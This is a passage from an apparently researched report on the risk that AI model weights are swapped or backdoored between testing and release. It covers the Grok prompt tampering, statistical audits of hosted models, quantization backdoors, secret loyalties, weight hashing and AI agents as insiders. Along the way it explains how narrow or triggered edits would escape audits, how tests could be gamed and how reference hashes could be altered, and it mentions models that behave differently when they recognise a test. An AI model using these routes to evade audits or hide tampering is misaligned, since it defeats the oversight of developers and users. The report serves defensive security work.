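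These accounts come from the company at fault, which had reason to present the problems as honest mistakes. They are still good evidence that a developer can serve a degraded model for weeks without its own tests showing why. In both episodes, users noticed and complained because the faults affected ordinary requests, and a saboteur would try to avoid that.

### Unauthorized changes to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could see the line because xAI let users read its prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed the change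 after users pointed it out.

On May 14, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. The company reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

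This case is the closest here to insider sabotage, because someone with access altered a live system after its review, apparently without the company's approval. But they changed the instructions and not the weights, and there is little evidence about who did it. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not name anyone or explain how the change got past the review. Some of Grok's replies to users blamed a "rogue employee", but these are not evidence, because they were not based on any special knowledge of who edited the prompt and may simply have repeated news reports.

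xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and public copies of Grok's prompts on GitHub. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders criticize them, but it doesn't prove that Grok is running the published version. XZ Utils also had a public repository, but its compromised release archives did not match the code there.

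Grok failed again in July, when it posted Nazi references, sometimes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the team traced this to a July 7 update to code that the bot depended on. Musk had earlier said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The two explanations are compatible, but outsiders can't check either.

People noticed the May change within a day because it affected public answers to all sorts of questions. If the same person had added an instruction that applied only to certain users in private conversations, the public might not have noticed it.

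### How outsiders test a model service

Customers of a hosted model see only its answers. Researchers have developed statistical audits that use those answers to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. The audits are mostly meant to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model to save money.

An auditor assumes that the service is honest and measures how surprising its answers would be under that assumption. The quality of an audit depends on its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it flags an honest service, and its power, which is the chance that it flags a dishonest one. An audit that never flags any service has a false-alarm rate of zero, but its power is also zero.

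The simplest ways to detect a substituted model are easy to defeat. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to train classifiers to recognize a model by its writing. Earlier researchers had distinguished different models this way with about 98% accuracy. But when the substitute was an 8-bit version of the same model, the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family and maker, and a system prompt can make it give a false name. A dishonest host can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

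Cai and colleagues also tested a method that compares two collections of answers, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how often answers have the same word in the same position, then shuffles the two collections together many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. When a host replaced only 20% of a large model's answers with those of an 8-bit version, the method detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is the same as its false-alarm rate.

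*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service being audited. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary prompts and has a trusted copy of the model answer each of them 100 times. The auditor then scores every answer by how unlikely its words are according to the trusted copy, and ranks the service's answer to each prompt among the trusted copy's 100. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank. If its ranks bunch together across the prompts, the service differs from the trusted copy in some way.

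The researchers increased the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the host had added a hidden prompt that made the model ignore its safety rules. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions, but about 0.05 for 8-bit versions of two of the three models. The test also detected fine-tuning on just 500 examples.

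When applied to real services, the test showed that two companies' versions of a small Llama model differed from the trusted copy. Honest hosts also run models in different ways, so this doesn't show dishonesty. The older comparison test flagged another service whose main fault was leaving out a space at the start of each answer.

### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem of honest variation. Hosts choose their own settings and seldom publish them. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. An audit that compares a service with a single reference setup may wrongly flag an honest host that only uses a different temperature.

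The audit works with surprisal, which is −log *p* for a word to which the claimed model gave probability *p*. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The auditor runs each of the service's answers through a trusted copy of the model and calculates

*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation,

where the expected value and the standard deviation are what the model's own probabilities imply. Suppose an answer has 25 words, each with an expected surprisal of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected total is 25 and the standard deviation is √25 = 5. If the actual total is 42, then *z* = (42 − 25)/5 = 3.4.

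The auditor first finds the temperature at which the *z* scores of all the answers add up to as near zero as possible, which corrects for differences that affect every answer alike. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, the researchers ran the same procedure on the model's own answers under 16 to 19 legitimate setups. For each setup, they found the count that no more than 5% of batches exceeded, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. With 200 answers, the limit was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the type of request.

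Mei and colleagues audited 26 services that they classed as honest, which offered two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each service. To simulate dishonest hosts, the researchers mixed answers from other models into those of the claimed model. When 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. On the short-answer tests, two older methods had no power to detect the main substitutes once the researchers set the methods' thresholds to tolerate the same range of honest setups.

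The three failures all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the old model supplied a quarter of the answers and the auditor sent 400 requests. The audit could therefore miss an entirely different set of weights when the two models wrote similarly enough.

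### Why a narrow edit would probably escape

A cheaper model writes a little differently on nearly every topic, so each answer gives an auditor some evidence. Somebody sabotaging a model after its tests would more likely want it to behave normally except in a few situations. If an edit changes 1% of the answers to ordinary requests, an auditor who sends 200 requests would expect two changed answers. Even with API-TAIL's lowest limit, the auditor needs at least six unusual ones. Even if every changed answer looked unusual, the chance that they alone would reach six is below 2%. A larger audit would help in this case, but not if the edit depends on a secret phrase that the auditor never sends.

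The changed answers might not look unusual either. API-TAIL detects words that the claimed model would be unlikely to write, but code with a security flaw can consist entirely of likely words, since models also write such code by accident.

The fine-tuning result of Zhu and colleagues is the best evidence on the other side, because it shows that even a little extra training can noticeably change a model's answers. But they did not try to hide the changes. An attacker could train the model to keep its usual answers except where the attacker wants different ones, much as researchers trained the models in the conversion experiments to look normal until quantization. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against an attacker who knows how it works.

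Some newer audits don't count an edit to a model's weights as a substitution. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor secretly assigns each model a list of words. A small trained addition makes the model favor those words in the summaries of its reasoning that users see, and the auditor counts how often they appear. Zhang, Sun and colleagues define a model's identity as its family and size, so an altered copy would count as the same model. Its summaries would probably pass if the addition still worked on the altered weights.

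All of these methods also need a trusted copy of the model or, in the last case, the provider's cooperation. Outsiders have no such copy of OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models. They could save a service's answers and look for changes later, but if somebody swapped the weights before launch, they would have no answers from the tested model to compare. The developer has the tested weights and could run the audits itself, but it could also recompute the exact numbers behind an answer, which is a more sensitive method.

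Cai and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities a model gives to each word is more sensitive than comparing its text. But many services don't provide those probabilities, and differences in hardware and software change them slightly even when the model is the same. The researchers see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that let outsiders verify which program and weights are loaded. With a small model on one GPU, this protection reduced the server's word output by about 3% when it handled 64 requests at once and by about 15% when it handled one.

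This approach could catch a narrow edit, because the proof covers the loaded weights regardless of how the model behaves. Someone would still need the hash of the tested weights for comparison, the host would have to adopt the technology, and users would have to trust the chip's maker. The approach would not have prevented Anthropic's compiler bug, because the proof would have correctly shown that the chip was running the faulty program.

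## Expert assessments of the risk that a model is swapped before release

Nobody has measured how likely it is that someone will swap an AI model between its tests and its release. There are no known cases, and a careful swap might never become public, because the statistical audits described earlier would probably miss a narrow edit. People who assess the risk judge it by who can access the weights, what an attacker would gain and which checks could stop a swap. Most of them propose hashing and signing the weights, and several want a rule that nobody can release a model alone. They disagree more about how much a swap matters compared with other ways of corrupting a model.

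### Google's case for extending software controls

Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* that Google can extend the system it already had for stopping insiders from altering its software to cover models. They treat training as a build. The training framework, the code that defines the model and the datasets are the sources and dependencies, and the model is the finished package.

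Their confidence comes from about a decade of work on Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg runs programs across Google's data centers, and Binary Authorization controls which programs it may run. Google designed it mainly to guard against insiders. Teammates usually trust each other, but as a company grows, so does the chance that some employee is dishonest or has a hacked computer. Under Binary Authorization, more than one person must approve each code change, a hardened system must build the program, and the build must leave a tamper-evident record of the source code it used. Nobody can change a running service's settings alone. In 2021, Google published a version for other organizations, which became SLSA.

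A rule like this would have made the XZ Utils attack much harder, because Jia Tan could write, sign and publish a release without anyone else's approval. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that an insider could overwrite selected weights, and that a team might deploy a badly tested model because it received the wrong one. In April 2024 Google was starting to sign a provenance record for each model, tied to the account that had trained it. Once this was in place, the company expected to detect any insider who overwrote a model. Its internal catalog also gave every model version a unique identifier and a SHA-256 hash.

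Training is harder to fit into the scheme because engineers often train a model in a series of improvised steps that no central file records, and they can feed new data or code into a run that has already started. The higher SLSA levels require that the person who starts a build cannot control the program that writes its provenance record. Google would need standard training systems that meet this requirement and work with AI chips. It was considering whether it could reconstruct the provenance records from its logs of who had read which files, although such logs are hard to match to particular models.

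These difficulties mostly concern the build question. A developer that can't prove how it trained a model can still hash the finished file and refuse to serve any other, so Google's argument is stronger for swaps than for tampering during training. It is weakest on conversion. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that quantization doesn't lose enough precision to make a model mispredict, but Rane's measurements and the quantization backdoors contradict this. Chaudhuri and colleagues also want a new provenance record for every quantized model, which would at least show which weights it was made from.

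Good controls also have to be convenient. Hugging Face lets developers sign the models they upload, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few do, probably because managing the keys is tedious. Google's signing library avoids long-lived keys. It can also sign every checkpoint during training, so that an attacker can't make an interrupted run resume from a corrupted checkpoint. Google left this feature off by default because large checkpoints take time to sign.

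The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, later recommended the stricter practice. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) advises developers to sign checkpoints and verify them before each further stage of training. It notes that different teams usually handle initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that the model is kept in separate storage between these stages. If the permissions or signatures there are weak, an insider could change the weights and affect many applications without anyone noticing. This recommendation isn't evidence of how many developers follow the practice.

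### Poisoned data first, swaps second

Banerjee and Aarne put poisoned training data at the top of their list, and there is a good case for that ranking. Anyone who can publish text on the web can try it, while a swap requires access to the developer's systems. Poisoning could also work even if filters catch nearly all of it. Banerjee and Aarne start from the 250 malicious documents, or about 287,000 tokens, that were enough in the experiments mentioned earlier. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to publish a thousand times as much, but those 287 million tokens are still only 0.00029% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The estimate assumes that a model with 5 trillion weights is as easy to poison as the models in the experiments, which had at most 13 billion.

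Swaps are the only direct attack on a model's weights that worries the experts. They don't estimate how often swaps might happen, but they rate insiders as moderately likely to attack a model's integrity in some way. Insiders know the systems and the gaps in monitoring, though the threat of prosecution should deter some of them.

In an earlier post, Banerjee points out that swaps get around every defense that protects the training data, which is the best reason to worry about them. One such defense would be to run all the training data through the finished model and watch for misbehavior, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive and would work only if nobody could have tampered with the stored data. It also wouldn't help against a swap, because the trigger would be in the attacker's private data.

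Replacing the stored file without being caught is probably harder than it sounds. Cloud storage can keep old versions and record who changed what, and colleagues who use the model every day might notice a difference. An insider might find it easier to train an altered model, present it as an improvement and persuade the company to adopt it. The company would then run its tests on the altered model, so the insider would have to hide the alteration from the evaluators but would not need to tamper with the released file.

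A swap is easier if nobody checks the records. Banerjee notes that having the information to detect an attack is different from looking for one, and suspects that AI developers may be moving too fast to make some easy checks. During the two months that Codecov's altered script was going out, customers could have compared it with a published hash, but only one is known to have reported a mismatch.

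Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorize each deployment and an independent party to confirm that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint. The developer would log who approved the model, what tests it had passed and how it was supposed to behave. After release, the developer would periodically check the models it serves against reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They acknowledge that many of their proposed security measures would slow employees down, which is one reason companies don't adopt them.

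Independent confirmation matters as much as the number of approvals. Five managers may all approve "version 7", but if nobody compares the hash of the file on the servers with the hash of the file the evaluators tested, an insider can attach that name to different weights.

### When the attacker runs the company

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) lists AI company executives and hostile states among those a model might secretly serve. It argues that market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company admits to, but that hidden ones need technical defenses. It presents detection as fairly promising, because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary and defenders can test whether a model favors likely beneficiaries.

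Executives are difficult to guard against because they can often override the controls discussed so far. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives may also influence the internal reviews meant to catch them. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. None of these frauds involved an AI model, so they are better evidence about motives and weak oversight than about the chance of a swap.

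Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars it sold had the same kind of software as the cars it submitted for testing, so comparing them would have revealed nothing. An executive who could influence an AI model's training might prefer this approach to swapping the model after testing, because the hashes of the tested and released models would match and the approvals would be genuine.

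A rule that binds only junior staff leaves out some of the people with the most opportunity to swap a model. The rule would bind executives only if the systems that load the weights refused unapproved files no matter who asked, and if changing that restriction required approval from people the executives can't dismiss.

### Recovering from a swap without readable source code

If somebody corrupts a program, its developers can usually read the source code and build a clean copy, but model weights have no comparable source to read. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare a model to a compiled program, except that engineers can often work out what a compiled program does by taking it apart, while they can observe a model's behavior on only a small fraction of possible inputs.

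This difference matters less for swaps than for corrupted training. After a swap, the developer needs only the exact file that the evaluators tested, which it can restore from a backup in minutes or hours without reconstructing the model from its data. If it has lost that file, or can no longer tell which copy is genuine, it is much worse off than a software company. Retraining would be expensive and would probably produce different weights, so the developer would have to repeat the tests too.

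The lack of readable source also makes it harder to find out what an attacker wanted. Investigators of the SolarWinds attack could study the added code and see that it contacted outside servers. Investigators of a swapped model could compare its weights with the original's and find every number that had changed, but they could not tell from those differences what the new model was meant to do or for whom. Comparing its answers and internal activity with those of a clean copy would help, but they might still not find a secret trigger. A developer would therefore do well to keep the altered file when restoring the original, and to assume that any work the altered model did is compromised.

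### Few custodians and few master copies

Debian's volunteers have to check tens of thousands of packages from thousands of separate projects. A frontier AI company releases a few major models each year and controls all the official copies, so it can check each model carefully and doesn't need to persuade millions of users to install a verification tool.

However, the number of copies grows after the final checkpoint. A company may serve one model on several types of chip and in several companies' data centers, with a separate conversion for each that needs its own reference hash and a record linking it to the tested weights. This is still far less work than Debian has, so the small number of master copies is mostly an advantage.

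Having few custodians is a less clear-cut advantage. Suppose five employees can approve a release, and each independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having a stolen login. If one approval is enough, the chance that at least one of them could release a bad model is about 4.9%. If two are required, at least two of the five have to be compromised, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. This improvement assumes that the risks are independent. If all five report to one executive, or an intruder can take over all their accounts through the same login system, the second approval adds much less protection.

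When a company keeps its weights secret, there is also nobody outside the company to notice a mistake. The outsiders who discovered the SolarWinds, Codecov and XZ attacks all had a copy of the corrupted file to examine, but customers never get a copy of secret weights. Keeping the weights secret does protect them from theft.

### Who holds the reference hash?

The Codecov case showed that a hash comparison works only if the attacker can't also change the recorded hash. An employee who deploys a model and keeps the record of what the evaluators tested could swap the model and change the recorded hash to match.

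Proprietary software has the same weakness, so the difference is one of degree. For AI models, the problem starts earlier, during testing. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that evaluations have no security guarantees and rely on implicit trust in the evaluator. They suggest running evaluations on protected hardware that signs the scores, which could tie each result to a particular set of weights.

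Without something like this, an outside evaluator who tests a model through the company's servers has to rely on the company to say which weights produced the answers. The company may also be mistaken. If someone inside has pointed the test service at a different checkpoint, the company will record the intended model's hash next to results from another model.

A simple improvement is to give the reference hash to people who don't report to whoever deploys the model, such as a separate security team, an outside evaluator or a government body. The company could even publish the hash on the day the tests end, because nobody can recover the weights from it. Publishing it would stop anyone from quietly changing the record later, and an auditor with access to the servers could compare the deployed model's hash with the published one. Users still would not be able to check which model is answering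 them.

### Why swap a model if the tests would miss the fault anyway?

The best argument for treating swaps as a secondary problem is that an attacker who can plant behavior that the evaluators won't find has no need to replace the model afterward. The evaluators will approve the corrupted weights, the company will sign them, and every later hash comparison will succeed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who saw only a small model's answers rarely detected a planted loyalty, even when they knew whom the model favored.

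The argument applies to attackers who can either plant a fault before the tests or swap the model afterwards, and who pick whichever is less likely to be caught. It implies that the value of identity checks depends on the quality of the tests. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Chance that the tests catch a planted fault | Chance that identity checks catch a swap | Attacker's better option | Chance of catching the attacker |
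|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Plant the fault | 10% |
| 10% | 95% | Plant the fault | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | Swap the model | 20% |
| 80% | 95% | Plant the fault | 80% |

While the tests are poor, better identity checks make no difference to this attacker, who wouldn't swap the model anyway. Once the tests improve, the attacker switches to swapping the model, and weak identity checks cancel most of the improvement. A developer that expects its tests to improve should therefore have the identity checks ready beforehand. People who fund evaluations also have a reason to care about hashes, since the tests protect users only if the tested model is the one in service.

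Many attackers don't have both options. An intruder with a stolen storage key, like the one who breached Codecov, may be able to replace a finished file but not influence training. Someone who decides to act only after the tests are over is too late to plant anything earlier. Identity checks are already useful against both kinds of attacker, however poor the tests are.

Some faults are also so obvious that even today's tests would catch them. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Claude Fable 5.1, without safeguards, and the company's refusal tests would easily have distinguished it from the public version. An insider who wanted to deploy such a version would have to swap it in after the evaluation. They would not have to train a new model, because the company already had one. The same is true of older checkpoints that failed a test. An honest employee could also deploy one of these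 models by mistake, and a hash comparison would catch that error as well as it would catch a deliberate swap.

Comparing hashes is also easier than developing better tests for hidden loyalties. It uses ordinary software and little computing, whereas better tests require research that may take years. Even if swaps are much less likely than poisoned data, it makes sense for a developer to guard against them while it works on detecting hidden loyalties.

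### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent working inside a developer may have the access needed to swap a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents used inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Anthropic has since disclosed an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted, which Mowshowitz lists among the company's lapses in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Such lapses create an opportunity for a swap but don't show that any agent would attempt one, and simulated tests are limited evidence of whether one would. Anthropic urges caution in interpreting how often agents misbehaved in its simulations, because its researchers were deliberately searching for failures and a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. A rule that requires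 two approvals should count several copies of one model as a single approver, since they could share the same fault. Requiring at least one approval from a human and preventing agents from editing the reference hash would be safer.

### What developers have disclosed about their controls

Outsiders know little about how well these controls work inside AI companies. One of the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This category presumably includes a model that someone trained to do harm and then swapped in. The argument for the claim takes up less than a page, compared with about 12 pages on why severe misalignment that arises by accident and affects all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists weight security, isolated environments and reviews of code changes among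 the measures that restrict what Anthropic's models can do inside the company.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the same report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, although it removed nothing. The review is about models that develop bad goals in training, so it is weak evidence about whether an employee could replace a model.

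Giving reviewers more access may limit what they can tell the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators much more information, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. The assessment covered the speed of AI research, where trade secrets are a concern. A developer would have less reason to hide whether it compares the hashes of tested and served weights, because the answer would not help a competitor train a better model.

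An outside auditor could ask to see the most recent comparison, or test the controls directly. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organize exercises in which intelligence staff try to break into AI developers' systems. One exercise could be to replace a model on an internal test service with a harmlessly altered copy and record how long it takes anyone to notice. A few such trials would measure the chance of catching a real attack, which experts have so far only been able to guess, but would not show how likely an attack is.
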